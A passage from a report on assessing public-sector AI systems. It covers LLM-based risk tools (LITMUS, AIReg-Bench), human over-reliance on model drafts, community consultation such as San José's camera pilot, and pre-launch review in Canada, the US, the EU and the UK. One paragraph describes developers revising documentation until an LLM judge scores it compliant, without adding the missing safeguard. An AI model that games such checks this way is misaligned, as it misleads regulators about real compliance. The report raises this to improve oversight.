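With the positive wording, searching for evidence barely changed the verdicts. With the negative wording, LITMUS raised 11 false alarms and the plain model raised 55, which the paper presents as a clear advantage for LITMUS. But LITMUS missed 23 real risks that the plain model caught. An office that considers a missed risk at least twice as bad as a false alarm would be better off with the plain model here, because the 23 missed risks would outweigh the 44 fewer false alarms.

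Tirupathi and colleagues conclude that LITMUS is not sensitive to how someone words the claim. Their counts suggest otherwise. Switching to the negative wording cut the number of risks LITMUS reported from 229 to 188, a bigger change than the plain model's rise from 231 to 255. The F1 score is 0.91 with either wording only because fewer false alarms offset the missed risks. A program that answered "risk" every time would score 0.77. (The paper also gives an accuracy of 94% for LITMUS with the negative wording, but the counts in the same table work out at 89%.)

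The better argument for LITMUS is that its sources exist. It takes its links from a search engine, so a reader can at least open them. When the researchers checked 75 citations from the plain model, only a third had the title of a real publication, and 14 had the correct author, year, place of publication and link.

LITMUS can cite a real source that has little bearing on the system being assessed. One of the paper's sample cards concerns a system that analyses data from vehicle fleets to improve operations and driver safety. LITMUS lists exposure to toxic content as a risk with a probability of 98%, because one source states that training data from public websites probably contains such content. That may well be true, but it gives little reason to expect toxic content from a fleet-management system. Three experts examined a sample of 50 results and judged whether each passage supported or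 contradicted the claim. A majority of them gave the same answer in 49 cases, and LITMUS matched that answer in 42. The experts agreed with one another only 62% of the time.

### The house-price case

One of the real incidents LITMUS missed was the closure of Zillow Offers, the home-buying business of a US property website, after inaccurate price predictions. The database lists the risk as a lack of capability or robustness. LITMUS received an anonymised description of a model that forecasts house prices to help users make decisions. It found publications reporting very accurate models of this kind and counted them as evidence against the risk.

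Those publications show that some models predicted prices well on their authors' data, but not that another company's model would stay accurate when the market changed. The description also left out that the company bought homes based on its forecasts, which was why errors were so expensive. The researchers had told the model to describe only the AI's tasks when it rewrote the incidents, so it removed the kind of context that Piorkowski and colleagues ask for. The benefits office could run into the same problem if it asked whether wrong flags were a risk, because a search might turn up papers on fraud models with 95% accuracy.

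LITMUS is also weak on harms that nobody has written about. If it finds no clear evidence either way, it gives the same verdict as when the evidence contradicts the risk. The Canadian questionnaire similarly treats some unknown effects as minor. The researchers advise users to read such LITMUS results as gaps in the evidence. The MIT list doesn't include loss of income while a decision is pending, so the office would have to think of arrears itself before it could look for evidence on them.

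Tirupathi and colleagues do not claim that their system can decide which risks matter. A search can show whether anyone has documented a harm in similar systems. Whether the risk is relevant to a particular use also depends on which harms people think are worth considering, and equally well-informed experts may reasonably disagree about that. LITMUS does not estimate how likely or severe a harm would be, or how it would differ between groups. The researchers therefore leave the judgement to people and provide the sources as a record that an auditor can follow. This is a sensible division of work, but a busy reader who sees a card with "98%" next to a risk could easily think the judgement has already been made.

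### Judging documents against the AI Act

Other tools start from finished documents and judge whether they meet a legal requirement. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do this. Hardly any technical documentation of real high-risk systems is public, so a language model invented the test's 120 excerpts for eight uses, including credit scoring and exam proctoring. Each excerpt covers one of five articles on providers' duties, such as risk management, data governance or human oversight. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

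Three legal experts rated each excerpt from 1, a very low probability of compliance, to 5, a very high one. They came from a team of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers. Ten language models then rated the same excerpts, with the text of the relevant article to hand. The main measures of agreement both have this form:

agreement = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

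Marino and colleagues measured agreement among the experts with Krippendorff's alpha, which can handle several raters who each score only some of the items. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Alpha was 0.651, so the experts disagreed about 35% as much as they would have by chance. The researchers call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Much of the disagreement came from two experts, one consistently strict and the other consistently lenient, and without them alpha would have been 0.786.

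The researchers compared each model's scores with the median of the three expert scores, using a quadratically weighted Cohen's kappa. This measure of agreement squares the gaps between scores, so a three-point difference counts nine times as much as a one-point difference. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.863. It matched the median exactly for 60% of the 120 excerpts and was more than one point away for only 7.

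The gap between 0.863 and 0.651 does not show that the model is better than the experts, because the two figures are different statistics and taking the median removes the most unusual score before the comparison. For example, one excerpt on credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. A model that answered 5 would agree perfectly with the median, even though the expert who gave the 1 thought the system very probably broke the law.

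A fairer comparison in the paper replaces one expert at a time with the model. In 91% of these comparisons, which covered 60 excerpts, Gemini's score was at least as close to the remaining experts' scores as the replaced expert's score was. This is good evidence that the best model scores such excerpts about as well as a member of this team.

Other models scored the excerpts too generously. OpenAI's o3 mini scored above the experts' median for 54.2% of them and below it for 1.7%. A supplier that can choose its own checking tool has a reason to prefer such a model. When the researchers asked GPT-4o for harsher scores, its average overestimate fell from 0.46 points to 0.13, but its agreement with the experts also fell, from a kappa of 0.775 to 0.722.

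All ten models date from 2025 or earlier. The results for GPT-5.5 suggest that newer models know the Act well, but Virgolin and colleagues did not ask it to judge documents. AIReg-Bench also leaves out Article 27, so even a perfect score would be weak grounds for letting a model judge the office's own FRIA.

### A good document and a bad system

Even if a language model agreed completely with the experts, that would not show that a system complies with the law. The systems in AIReg-Bench don't exist, so the experts could only judge whether the text described a compliant system. Suppose the supplier of the fraud model writes that investigators can overrule any score. A lawyer and a language model might both give this a 5 without knowing whether the override works or whether investigators have time to use it. Buscemi and colleagues designed their software for regulatory sandboxes, where tests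 would produce evidence about the system itself.

Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write their documentation to suit the model that will judge it. A supplier with access to the same model could revise a paragraph until its score rose from 3 to 5. Everyone would benefit if the supplier also added a missing safeguard. But rewriting the paragraph alone takes less work, and the judging model would receive the same text whether or not the safeguard existed.

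Human assessors can get around this by asking questions, which a model that reads the file once cannot do. Compliance experts told the researchers that real assessments often involve a long exchange between lawyers, technical staff and regulators. In the benefits office, an assessor could ask an investigator when she last overruled a score, or ask the supplier to demonstrate how to overrule one.

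### What people do with a machine-written draft

The usual answer to all these problems is to have a person check the draft. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment*, Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues (2025) asked 12 safety and security experts to work with Llama 2 on a risk assessment for self-driving forestry machines. The model could look things up in 33 documents, including an earlier assessment from the railway sector. The experts tried it for 10 to 15 minutes and evaluated a complete assessment it had written.

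None of the 12 experts rated the assessment as trustworthy. Eight considered parts of it inaccurate, nine said it lacked information they expected, and five found parts so generic that they could have applied to almost any system. The risk levels often seemed arbitrary and had no comprehensible explanation. Still, six thought the assessment was useful for the project, and some argued that generic risks are worth listing because specialists tend to overlook the obvious. Ten would use the tool in their work, and nine liked the idea of using it to criticise an assessment that people had already written.

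Current models are far ahead of Llama 2 and would make fewer mistakes, but people wouldn't necessarily check their drafts better. These experts had 15 years of experience on average, they knew that language models invent things, and the researchers had asked them to look for faults. A caseworker rushing to finish a FRIA before a deadline works under different conditions, and people are less likely to suspect a draft with one error in 50 statements than one with ten.

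*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes over-reliance as using AI "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". The clearest figures come from medicine. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions first alone and then with a language model's advice. Their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%, so the advice helped overall. The researchers also looked at how physicians reacted when the model disagreed with them:

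| When the physician and the model disagreed | No supporting source | With a supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| Physician adopted correct advice | 34% | 77% |
| Physician resisted incorrect advice | 92% | 35% |

Sources made the physicians more willing to follow the model, whether it was right or wrong. The sources may not explain the whole change, because the physicians themselves rated whether a source supported the answer, and the questions with convincing sources may have differed in other ways. The figures are still a reason for caution with tools like LITMUS. Readers who look up a source become suspicious if it doesn't exist, but they may be satisfied if it is real, even when it is irrelevant.

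*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking data that an AI had extracted from documents: the full source text, the relevant passages, and an explanation written by a language model. The explanations made checking fast, but people who had them were less likely to detect errors. This is a reason for offices that want staff to check a draft to show them the sentence in the contract or test report that an answer relies on, rather than the model's explanation of why the answer is right.

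### Saving time without skipping the check

Marino and colleagues cite estimates that a compliance assessment under the AI Act can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. Drafting with a model could save some of that time, but how much depends on how long staff spend checking the draft. Suppose the benefits office would need 20 hours to write its assessment by hand. A model produces a draft containing 60 statements of fact, and a member of staff needs ten minutes to check each one against the records. Checking takes 10 hours, so the office saves about half its time. If nobody checks the draft, the office saves nearly all 20 hours, and the finished document looks the same as a checked one. Three of the experts in the forestry study said the extra work of checking was a drawback.

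Finding more possible harms is probably a better reason to use a language model than saving time. A far-fetched harm takes a few minutes to discuss, and one that staff had overlooked may be very useful. An invented fact about how the system works is a much more serious problem, because an official may rely on it when approving the launch. The office could therefore write its own descriptions and predictions first, then ask a model which harms and groups of people are missing. This is close to what nine of the 12 forestry experts wanted, and it also keeps the model's first list from limiting the discussion.

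If the office does let a model draft answers, it should record which ones and keep the uncorrected versions. If staff changed nothing, the draft may have been very good, but more likely nobody read it closely. The office can also measure over-reliance by hiding ten false statements in a draft before staff check it. If they find only four, they are probably missing a good share of the model's own mistakes too. The true share could be higher than the test suggests, because planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

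## Evidence from the people affected

Consultation means asking the people a system will affect, before launch, and treating their answers as evidence. They know things that aren't in the benefits office's files. For example, a tenant who has waited six weeks for housing support knows how late her rent can be before her landlord gives notice. A language model can't look this up, and the office's tests measure how often the fraud model flags honest people but not what happens to those people afterwards.

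### What people can tell an assessor

Some answers describe people's experience. For example, tenants might tell the office that they would rather borrow from relatives than submit an application that could lead to a visit from an investigator. No test on past applications would reveal this harm, because people who never applied are not in the data.

People may also care about something other than what the assessor is trying to fix. Notes on an algorithm design meeting from GSA (2024), the US federal agency for property and purchasing, cover a model meant to identify families who need early support. Participants wanted to know whether staff would treat families with respect and whether children would get meals and nappies. Simplifying the model did little to improve their trust or understanding.

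Some affected people reject a use outright. The council of benefit recipients in Amsterdam asked the city to end its welfare experiment, and a lower error rate would not have resolved their objection. The *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab*, a project of the US research institute Data & Society, ran pilots with a city, a South African service for survivors of gender-based violence and a wellness company. Participants there also questioned whether automation suited the problem. They predicted harms that the institute thinks a technical audit would have missed, such as retraumatising survivors or making people dependent on a wellness chatbot. They did not need technical knowledge of AI to raise these concerns.

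A tenant's account of her six weeks is good evidence of what happened to her, but weak evidence of how often the same thing happens to others. Her prediction about a system nobody has used yet is even weaker evidence. The office can check part of what she says, for instance by asking landlords when they give notice.

### Formats, and who is missing from them

Interviews take a lot of staff time but suit subjects, such as debt, that people don't like to discuss in front of neighbours. In a workshop, one person's story can remind others of their own experiences. Members of a standing panel learn enough over the years to ask awkward questions, but they also become less like ordinary applicants. Written comment is the cheapest format, but it favours people who have heard of the system, have time and write easily in the official language.

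Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), made with the GovAI Coalition of US public agencies, is built around workshops. Staff meet each group twice, for about 90 minutes each time. The first session explains AI in general, and the second presents the planned system and leaves an hour for discussion. The toolkit's requirements include interpreters, childcare, snacks, gift cards for participants and a fee for the local organisation that helps recruit them, so that people who would otherwise stay at home can attend.

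The lab's *Outreach Plan* tells staff to start with organisations that serve vulnerable or marginalised residents, or with workers whose jobs the system will change. This is sensible because people already trust those organisations, but it misses tenants who belong to none, and they may be the ones with nobody to borrow from.

Complaint records have a similar gap. In Data-Smart City Solutions' *Fellowship Field Notes*, a fellow working in San José's city government points out that residents report a problem only if they notice it, know how to report it and take the time.

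### San José's cameras

In July 2023, the city council of San José, California, told staff to find out whether image recognition could help enforce a 72-hour parking limit. Starting that December, a city car with cameras drove through the south of the city, and four companies ran the footage through their software. The software looked for potholes, rubbish, parking violations and vehicles with people living in them, and tents were a possible later target. According to Governing's *San Jose Is Using AI to Detect Homeless Camps. Will It Work?*, one company's software searched for signs that people lived in a vehicle, such as litter, rows of parked recreational vehicles (RVs) or a coffee maker on a dashboard.

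The city's chief information officer said the results would show outreach teams where to go. Mayor Matt Mahan said the city needed to know where the lived-in vehicles were "so that we can manage them". At the time, the council was working on new tow-away zones and a ban on RVs near schools. The city estimated that people were living in more than 800 RVs.

The city's digital privacy office had expected problems and was already working with the Data & Society lab on a community assessment. *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025) describes the process from the assessors' perspective. The assessors heard mainly from residents working for immigrant rights, while the city itself approached organisations representing homeless people. Many participants feared that the city would use the system to penalise people living in vehicles instead of helping them find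 housing. They wanted to know whether its purpose was enforcement, safety or services. They also talked about high rents and long waiting lists for shelters, which no change to the software could fix.

The findings were supposed to inform the evaluation of the pilot. Before that could happen, The Guardian published a front-page article by Todd Feathers that called the project the first of its kind in the country. Planetizen's summary, *San Jose Is Training AI to Identify Homeless Camps* (25 March 2024), adds that the city's housing department and non-profits that help homeless people told the newspaper they had not been involved in the pilot. This does not necessarily contradict the assessors, because an organisation can be invited and still not take part.

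Reporters then heard differing views from people who did not appear in the assessors' account. Governing quotes Tami Rule, who had moved into an RV with her husband after a fire destroyed their flat. Her biggest worry was strangers gawking at footage of the belongings they kept outside, but she wouldn't have minded if it helped somebody understand life in a camper. The head of a homelessness charity warned that towing takes away people's documents and medication along with their shelter. Pupils at a nearby high school wanted the city to be tougher.

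After the article, the city moved away from lived-in vehicles and encampments and towards road safety. The April 2024 version of its *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* page authorises using footage for parking violations, abandoned vehicles, potholes, bulky waste and graffiti, and does not mention tents or lived-in vehicles. This protection is weaker than it seems because a search for abandoned vehicles will also find occupied ones, and police could still request stored footage. A city press release, *San José AI Road Safety Pilot Data Shows 97% Accuracy* (2025), again lists lived-in vehicles among what the AI was trained to detect, although this may refer to the original set-up. The second-phase results in StateScoop's *San Jose, California, reports success with AI-powered streets pilot projects* concern potholes, dumped rubbish and vegetation.

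### Who changed the city's mind?

Young and Kneese write that the press article raised many of the same concerns as the residents, but they give it most of the credit for the city's response. Assessors have an incentive to exaggerate the effect of their own work, so this admission is fairly credible.

The assessment probably had more influence on what the city did instead. Residents had raised road safety as a priority during the sessions, and the city adopted it when it needed a new focus after pressure from the newspaper.

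The US Department of Transportation's *Road Safety Conditions Pilot in California Using Computer Vision and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which summarises the city's own status report, attributes the end of encampment detection to limited capacity and privacy concerns. It does not credit the article or the assessment. It also reports that lived-in vehicle detection was 12.5% accurate, compared with 97% for potholes. A city might well drop a feature that hardly works, whatever residents think of it. However, "privacy concerns" could be an official's phrase for what residents and reporters had been saying. The pilot cannot be rerun without the article, so how much each factor contributed remains a matter of judgement.

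City staff told Young and Kneese that a public assessment, or one published earlier, could have answered some of the concerns in the article. But homeless people may not want to speak at a public hearing, so Young and Kneese recommend open sessions on the project and separate, protected sessions for those most at risk.

San José continued consulting for the second phase, and the result reflects its choice of participants. Arias, of the non-profit US Ignite, which supported the city, describes two webinars in February 2025 aimed at groups such as bicycle clubs, followed by a stall at a car-free street festival and a survey. Respondents accepted the AI on condition that people oversaw it, and the project team put more emphasis on bike lanes. That may be an excellent decision, but the city had sought out cyclists, the group most likely to ask for it.

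### What visa applicants make of a published assessment

People also discuss official systems without being consulted. Das and colleagues used such discussions to study Canada's visa triage system. They collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on immigration in September 2025 and used software to group them into 42 topics. Only three topics, about 5% of the posts, were specifically about temporary resident visas, so the researchers read roughly 160 posts closely. They compared these with the immigration department's AIA and a peer review by the National Research Council.

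According to these documents, the system sorts applications by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. Officers make every refusal and do not see the triage rules. The department reported that the algorithm is not difficult to interpret, and the reviewers praised the transparency of its simple decision-tree design.

Applicants saw none of that clarity. One person posted about a friend who had declared C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours in Canada and received a refusal that cited insufficient funds. "Is this not enough?" the poster asked. Others answered such questions by guessing from their own cases. They suggested showing proof of property, getting a letter from an employer and not hinting at a wish to stay. People also estimated waiting times from their own cases. One wrote that the official figure had risen to 400 days, and another replied that the answer had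 come after 270. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused once had to decide whether to apply again before the birth or wait until the next year.

A decision tree may satisfy an auditor who wants to know whether the department can explain its model, but an applicant wants to know how much money is enough, and the AIA does not provide that information. Das and colleagues also worry that applicants who guess at the criteria may shape their paperwork to fit, which gives officers more to verify and lengthens the wait for later applicants.

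The study doesn't show that the algorithm caused the confusion. The posters rarely mention it, and an officer wrote the refusal about the C$1,500. Das and colleagues interviewed nobody, so they cannot tell whether these applicants had read the AIA or would have found it useful. But the posts contain information the department could have learned by asking applicants. Its AIA mentions consultations with academics, the privacy commissioner's office and immigration lawyers. Lawyers know a lot about refusals, but mainly from clients who can pay for their services.

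### A process with leverage: NHS imaging data

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, tried to give patients a say at a point where developers could not easily ignore them. Its *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022) sets out a process for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of scans that companies and researchers could use to develop medical AI. Applicants would first write down the possible benefits and harms of their project, then discuss them in a workshop with patients and members of the public, and revise the assessment. A data access committee would read the revised assessment before deciding whether to release the scans.

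The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Algorithmic impact assessment user guide* (2022) makes completing the assessment a condition of access to the scans, so a developer that skips the workshop gets no data. San José's residents, by contrast, had nothing the city needed. The committee could still release the scans against the patients' advice, but it would have to do so knowing their objections.

It is unclear whether the process was ever used in full. The institute's *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* (2022) reports that the NHS AI Lab, the health service's AI programme, had committed to a trial. Slides from the NHS AI Lab (2022) date the trial "from spring 2022", and the NHS Transformation Directorate's *Governing the use of data for AI* describes it as under way for collections such as the National Covid-19 Chest Imaging Database. The design is a good idea, but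 these sources don't name any developer that completed the process or any access decision that it affected.

### Cost, delay and the duty to listen

Consultation often costs less than officials fear. If the benefits office meets four groups of 12 people twice and pays everyone €40 a session, it pays them €3,840 in total. Interpreters, childcare, fees for organisations and staff time could multiply that several times, but the total would still be small compared with the roughly €500,000 that Amsterdam spent on Smart Check. Data & Society recommends its method to organisations that cannot afford a large technical team. That recommendation goes too far if it means skipping the tests, because a workshop cannot measure a false positive rate.

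Delay is a more serious objection, since a working fraud model might save public money every month. Young and Kneese reply that a slower timetable is valuable in itself, because it gives staff time to reflect and hear from residents while they can still change the plan. This is true early on, but once the office has signed the contract and trained its investigators, the same two-month delay costs more and is less likely to change the plan. The office should therefore hold the first sessions before it buys the model.

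Officials also object that the participants are unrepresentative. They usually are, but how much this matters depends on the question. Suppose that a delay would cause a particular harm, such as losing a deposit on a new flat, for 10% of applicants. Among 48 randomly chosen applicants, the chance that at least one faces it is

1 − 0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 0.99, or 99%

The workshops would almost certainly include someone who could tell the office about the harm. They could not show how common it is, because the 95% margin of error on a share of 10% would be more than 8 points either way. For a harm that affects 1% of applicants, the chance that even one of them attends falls to 38%. Real participants are not a random sample either, so the office does better to seek out people with irregular incomes or no savings than to aim for a cross-section of the town. It can then use a survey to estimate how common the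 harms found in the workshops are.

The strongest objection to consultation is that nobody has to act on what people say. The GDPR requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned "where appropriate", but not to follow them. A Canadian department earns mitigation points for consulting, whatever it does with the answers. The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that some participation is better than none. That is doubtful if an office can cite two evening meetings with tenants as proof of their support.

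Young and Kneese want assessors to report directly to senior decision-makers and perhaps to brief journalists, although a city may not let assessors in if it expects them to publicize its failings. More simply, the benefits office could promise before the first session to publish every objection with a reasoned reply, signed by the official who approves the model. The official could still decide to hold back rent money during investigations, but would have to explain why to the tenants.

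## Independent review and approval before launch

The official who signs the replies to tenants will usually also decide whether the fraud model goes live. By then the file contains the questionnaire, the test results and the workshop records, nearly all of it from people who worked on the project and would like it to launch. Independent review brings in someone who neither built the system nor wrote the assessment. Several kinds of people check a finished assessment, but most can only advise.

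| Who checks | What they bring | Power over the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague outside the project | Knowledge of the programme and its staff | Can comment |
| Outside expert | Specialist skills and less to lose by criticising | Can recommend changes |
| Internal board | Lawyers, privacy staff and managers who see many projects | Depends on the organisation's own rules |
| Senior official | Responsibility for the programme and its budget | Can refuse to accept the remaining risk |
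| Regulator | Legal powers and experience of other organisations | Can stop some systems, if it knows about them |

A colleague who reviews the assessment can easily find out how long investigations really take, but may hesitate to criticise a project that the director supports. EU law protects data protection officers from some of this pressure. A public body must have a data protection officer and ask for their advice on a DPIA. It may not tell the officer what to conclude or dismiss them for doing their job, but it can launch the system against their advice.

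### Canadian peer review, step by step

In Canada, outside experts review every system at Level II or above. For the first few years, the public seldom learned what the reviewers found. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* noted that departments did not have to publish anything about the reviews, and that the directive was unclear on when they should take place. The 2023 version of the directive required departments to publish the full review or a plain-language summary before the system went into production.

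Kelly Bronson and Jason Millar designed a model process and tried it out with teams across the government, according to the University of Ottawa's *Shaping responsible AI in government*. The Government of Canada's guide to peer review, published on 6 January 2025, draws on their work.

Under the Government of Canada's guide, the department chooses its own reviewers. They can come from any level of government, a university, a civil society organisation or a private company. They need five years of relevant experience or an equivalent mix of experience and education. One reviewer is enough at Levels II and III, but the guide strongly recommends more because the review covers both technical and ethical questions.

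Reviewers have to disclose any involvement in the system, any ties to the department and any payment for the review, though payment does not disqualify them. The department decides whether it can manage a conflict of interest and should find another reviewer if it cannot. The guide also warns departments against reviewing each other's systems, because each would have a reason to be lenient.

The department then hands over its file, which should include the AIA, staff instructions, source code, a description of the data, evidence of bias testing, privacy and security assessments, and a summary of what people said during consultation. The department should also volunteer any weaknesses it knows about. Reviewers get access to the model "where possible". If the department bought the system, it must get the documents from the supplier.

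The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review. It should come late enough for reviewers to see the system roughly as it will run, but early enough for the department to fix the problems they find.

Reviewers first check the AIA answers against the evidence and confirm the risk level. If something doesn't fit, they should pause the review until the department has resolved it, which is the closest the guide comes to giving them a veto. In the benefits office, a reviewer might well dispute a "moderate" rating for the economic harm of six weeks without rent money. The sixtieth mitigation point, for publishing the procedure for bias tests, would be harder to dispute. If the office has published it, the answer is correct and the reviewer has to accept Level II.

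The reviewers then consider whether the department is ready to comply with the directive. They look at data quality, fairness, privacy, security, model development, risk management, governance, staff training and readiness for real use. They assess the documents "without necessarily replicating the outputs", so they may accept a test report without rerunning the test.

In their report, the reviewers confirm or dispute the risk level and separate major issues, which often require substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. They also record which version of the model they reviewed. The Government of Canada's *Peer Review Report Template* has the department write the background section, including which clients the system will affect and how far it influences decisions. Reviewers should read that section with some suspicion, because the benefits office could describe its model as a tool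 for sorting cases and never mention the withheld payments.

Finally, the project lead drafts a response that commits to changes or explains why the department rejects a recommendation. The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme considers the report and the response before launch. The department publishes the report in English and French. If security, privacy or intellectual property concerns prevent this, it can instead publish a summary that it writes in consultation with the reviewer. The guide encourages but doesn't require departments to publish their response.

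The official who approves the system can refuse the launch, but the reviewer cannot. According to *Fair process* (2025), a thesis on automation in Canadian immigration, departments had published 26 AIAs by June 2025 and had rated no system at Level III or IV. If that is right, none of those systems needed approval from anyone above an assistant deputy minister.

### What reviewers found in Canada's immigration tools

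International Experience Canada lets young people from partner countries work and travel in Canada. In November 2023, the immigration department launched a tool that picks out routine work permit applications and approves their eligibility automatically. It uses fixed rules, not machine learning. An officer still checks whether each applicant is admissible and makes the final decision.

Data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed the tool. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model* summarises what they found and how the department replied. The reviewers had "no significant concerns" and described the model as highly accurate and easy to interpret. They recommended that the department state more clearly who would monitor the tool after launch and explain how it would train officers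 not to rely on it too much. An officer who knows that the tool has approved someone's eligibility might be less strict about the rest of the application.

On the first point, the department revised its quality assurance plan. Staff would fully reassess a random sample of applications by hand twice a week, analysts would produce weekly statistics, and a named branch would propose measures against any abuse the checks revealed. These commitments are specific enough that an auditor could find out whether staff kept them.

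In reply to the second recommendation, the department mostly described training that already existed. It had also left the tool's rules out of the officers' manual so that officers would not rely on them. This may help, but officers who don't know the rules will find it harder to notice when one is wrong. The department also warned that officers might start refusing more of the applications that the tool had not approved, a risk that does not appear in the reviewers' recommendations. It said that its measures would reduce this risk too.

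The review seems to have improved the tool's monitoring plan. It is weaker evidence that the tool works, because the reviewers relied on documents the department supplied. Reviewing documents may be enough for a short list of fixed rules, which a data scientist can follow on paper, but it would not be enough for the fraud model, whose errors show up only when someone runs it on real cases.

In 2018, before the directive existed, the National Research Council reviewed the visa triage system that Das and colleagues studied. The Open Government Portal shows that the department released the AIA in January 2022 and modified the record in January 2025. *Fair process* reports that the department published the review at the time of that modification, about three years after the AIA. According to the portal's entry for the system, the review does not cover everything the directive requires.

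*Fair process* adds that the department blacked out a line in the published review about the council's recommendation to work jointly on facial recognition. If the council was proposing itself as a partner, it had a reason to stay on good terms with the department it was reviewing.

Reviewers may also be unable to examine a supplier's software because its workings are secret. The Canada Border Services Agency's ReportIn app lets people who must report to the agency do so from their phones. It checks their faces and locations, and trained staff review every report, according to the portal's entry for the app. Amazon supplies the facial recognition. *Fair process* reports that the government department that reviewed the app had difficulty assessing and testing it because the department could not see how Amazon's software works. The app launched anyway. Staff can catch some mistakes by looking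 at the photos, but a reviewer who can't test the software can't tell them how many mistakes to expect, or whose faces it is most likely to get wrong.

### The US: a colleague's comments and a signature

The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum on high-impact AI allows US federal agencies to keep the whole review in-house, provided that the independent reviewer did not directly help to develop the system. The previous administration's memorandum, from March 2024, was more specific and required reviewers to look at results from real-world tests and judge whether the expected benefits outweighed the risks.

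The independent reviewer can only comment, but the official who has to sign for the remaining risk can block the launch by not signing. The chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices, including the impact assessment, so a waiver can also remove the independent review. The agency has to report the waiver to OMB but does not need OMB's agreement.

One of the two grounds for a waiver is that review would unacceptably impede critical operations. This rule is understandable, but it favours agencies that launched a model before assessing it. An agency whose payments already run through an unreviewed model has a much better case for a waiver, because switching the model off could leave thousands of people without money. If an agency has managed for years without a fraud model, it would struggle to show that a two-month review unacceptably impedes its critical operations.

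The officer who decides on waivers is also supposed to promote the use of AI. A White House fact sheet on the memorandum calls chief AI officers "change agents and AI advocates". These two duties don't always conflict, since a scandal would also set adoption back. But an officer who has promised the head of the agency ten new systems this year may be too willing to waive safeguards to deliver them.

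### Europe: ask first, or notify afterwards

Article 36 of the GDPR gives an outside body the power to stop a system before launch, but the organisation has to report itself, by consulting the data protection authority about any high risk that it cannot reduce. (The wording of the article could also cover risks that safeguards would reduce, but the recitals and the regulators' guidelines support the narrower reading.)

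The organisation sends the authority its DPIA, the purposes and means of the processing, and the planned safeguards. If the authority thinks the plan would break the law, it has eight weeks to give written advice. It can take six more if the case is complex, and it can pause the deadline while it waits for information. It may also use its other powers, including banning the processing. A missed deadline does not count as approval, and the authority can still intervene later.

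The weak point is that the organisation rates its own remaining risk. If the benefits office promises to close every investigation within 15 working days and rates the remaining risk as "medium", it does not need to consult the authority. An office that admits it has only 12 investigators for the work of 20 would have to rate the risk as high and might wait 14 weeks or more for an answer. Article 36 contains a remedy that would suit benefits offices, because it lets member states require organisations to get the authority's permission for processing in the public interest, including for social protection, however they rate the risk.

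The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) involves no such step. The deployer only has to notify the market surveillance authority and can launch without a reply, and nobody has to read the FRIA first. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, deployers may even be exempt from notifying in the cases covered by Article 46(1), where an authority has let a system onto the market without the usual conformity assessment for exceptional reasons such as public security. Under other articles of the AI Act, the market surveillance authority can investigate a system that presents a risk and order the office to correct it or stop using it, and bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask the authority to organise technical tests.

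*Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, argues that authorities should be able to review FRIAs in advance because this could prevent harm, scandal and the resulting costs. The obvious objection is workload. An authority that received 500 FRIAs a year and spent three days on each would need 1,500 working days, or about seven full-time staff. That seems affordable for a national regulator, but three days would only be enough to read the file and ask a few questions. Spending three weeks on each, with time for tests, would require 34 people. An authority could reasonably read every FRIA quickly and choose the worst 50 for a proper examination before launch.

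### Snap's My AI: a review after the launch

The UK's version of the GDPR has the same basic rules, and one case there shows how a regulator deals with a poor assessment when the product is already in use. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, released a chatbot called My AI that ran on OpenAI's technology. Paying British subscribers got it in February 2023 and all British users in April. Snap had assessed the data protection risks before the launch.

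The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, began investigating that June. On 6 October 2023, it announced a preliminary enforcement notice, which provisionally found that Snap's assessment had not adequately covered the risks of generative AI, particularly to users aged 13 to 17. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw My AI from British users until it had produced an adequate assessment. The ICO stressed that it had not yet concluded that Snap had broken the law, and that Snap could respond before any final decision.

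After Snap revised its assessment, the ICO announced on 21 May 2024 that it was closing the case. It said Snap had reviewed the risks more thoroughly, had shown that it had put appropriate safeguards in place, and now had an assessment that complied with the law. The ICO issued no enforcement notice and published its full decision the following month. Stephen Almond, a senior ICO official, called the case a "warning shot" for the industry.

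The threat of withdrawal probably did a lot to make Snap take the ICO's concerns seriously, and a regulator with no power to stop the product would have had less influence. But almost 15 months had passed since the first release, and teenagers could use the chatbot throughout. The ICO was also judging whether Snap had assessed and reduced the risks as the law requires, a narrower question than whether a chatbot is good for a 14-year-old.

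Snap's My AI was hard to overlook. It was the first generative AI built into a major messaging platform in Britain, and the ICO put Snapchat's British audience at 21 million people a month. A fraud model in one town's benefits office would not attract that attention, so the regulator might never find out if the model's assessment were as thin as the ICO thought Snap's was.

### The judgements that stay with people

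Software can add up a score, and a language model can assess a document against the text of a law, but the reviewer and the official still have several decisions to make.

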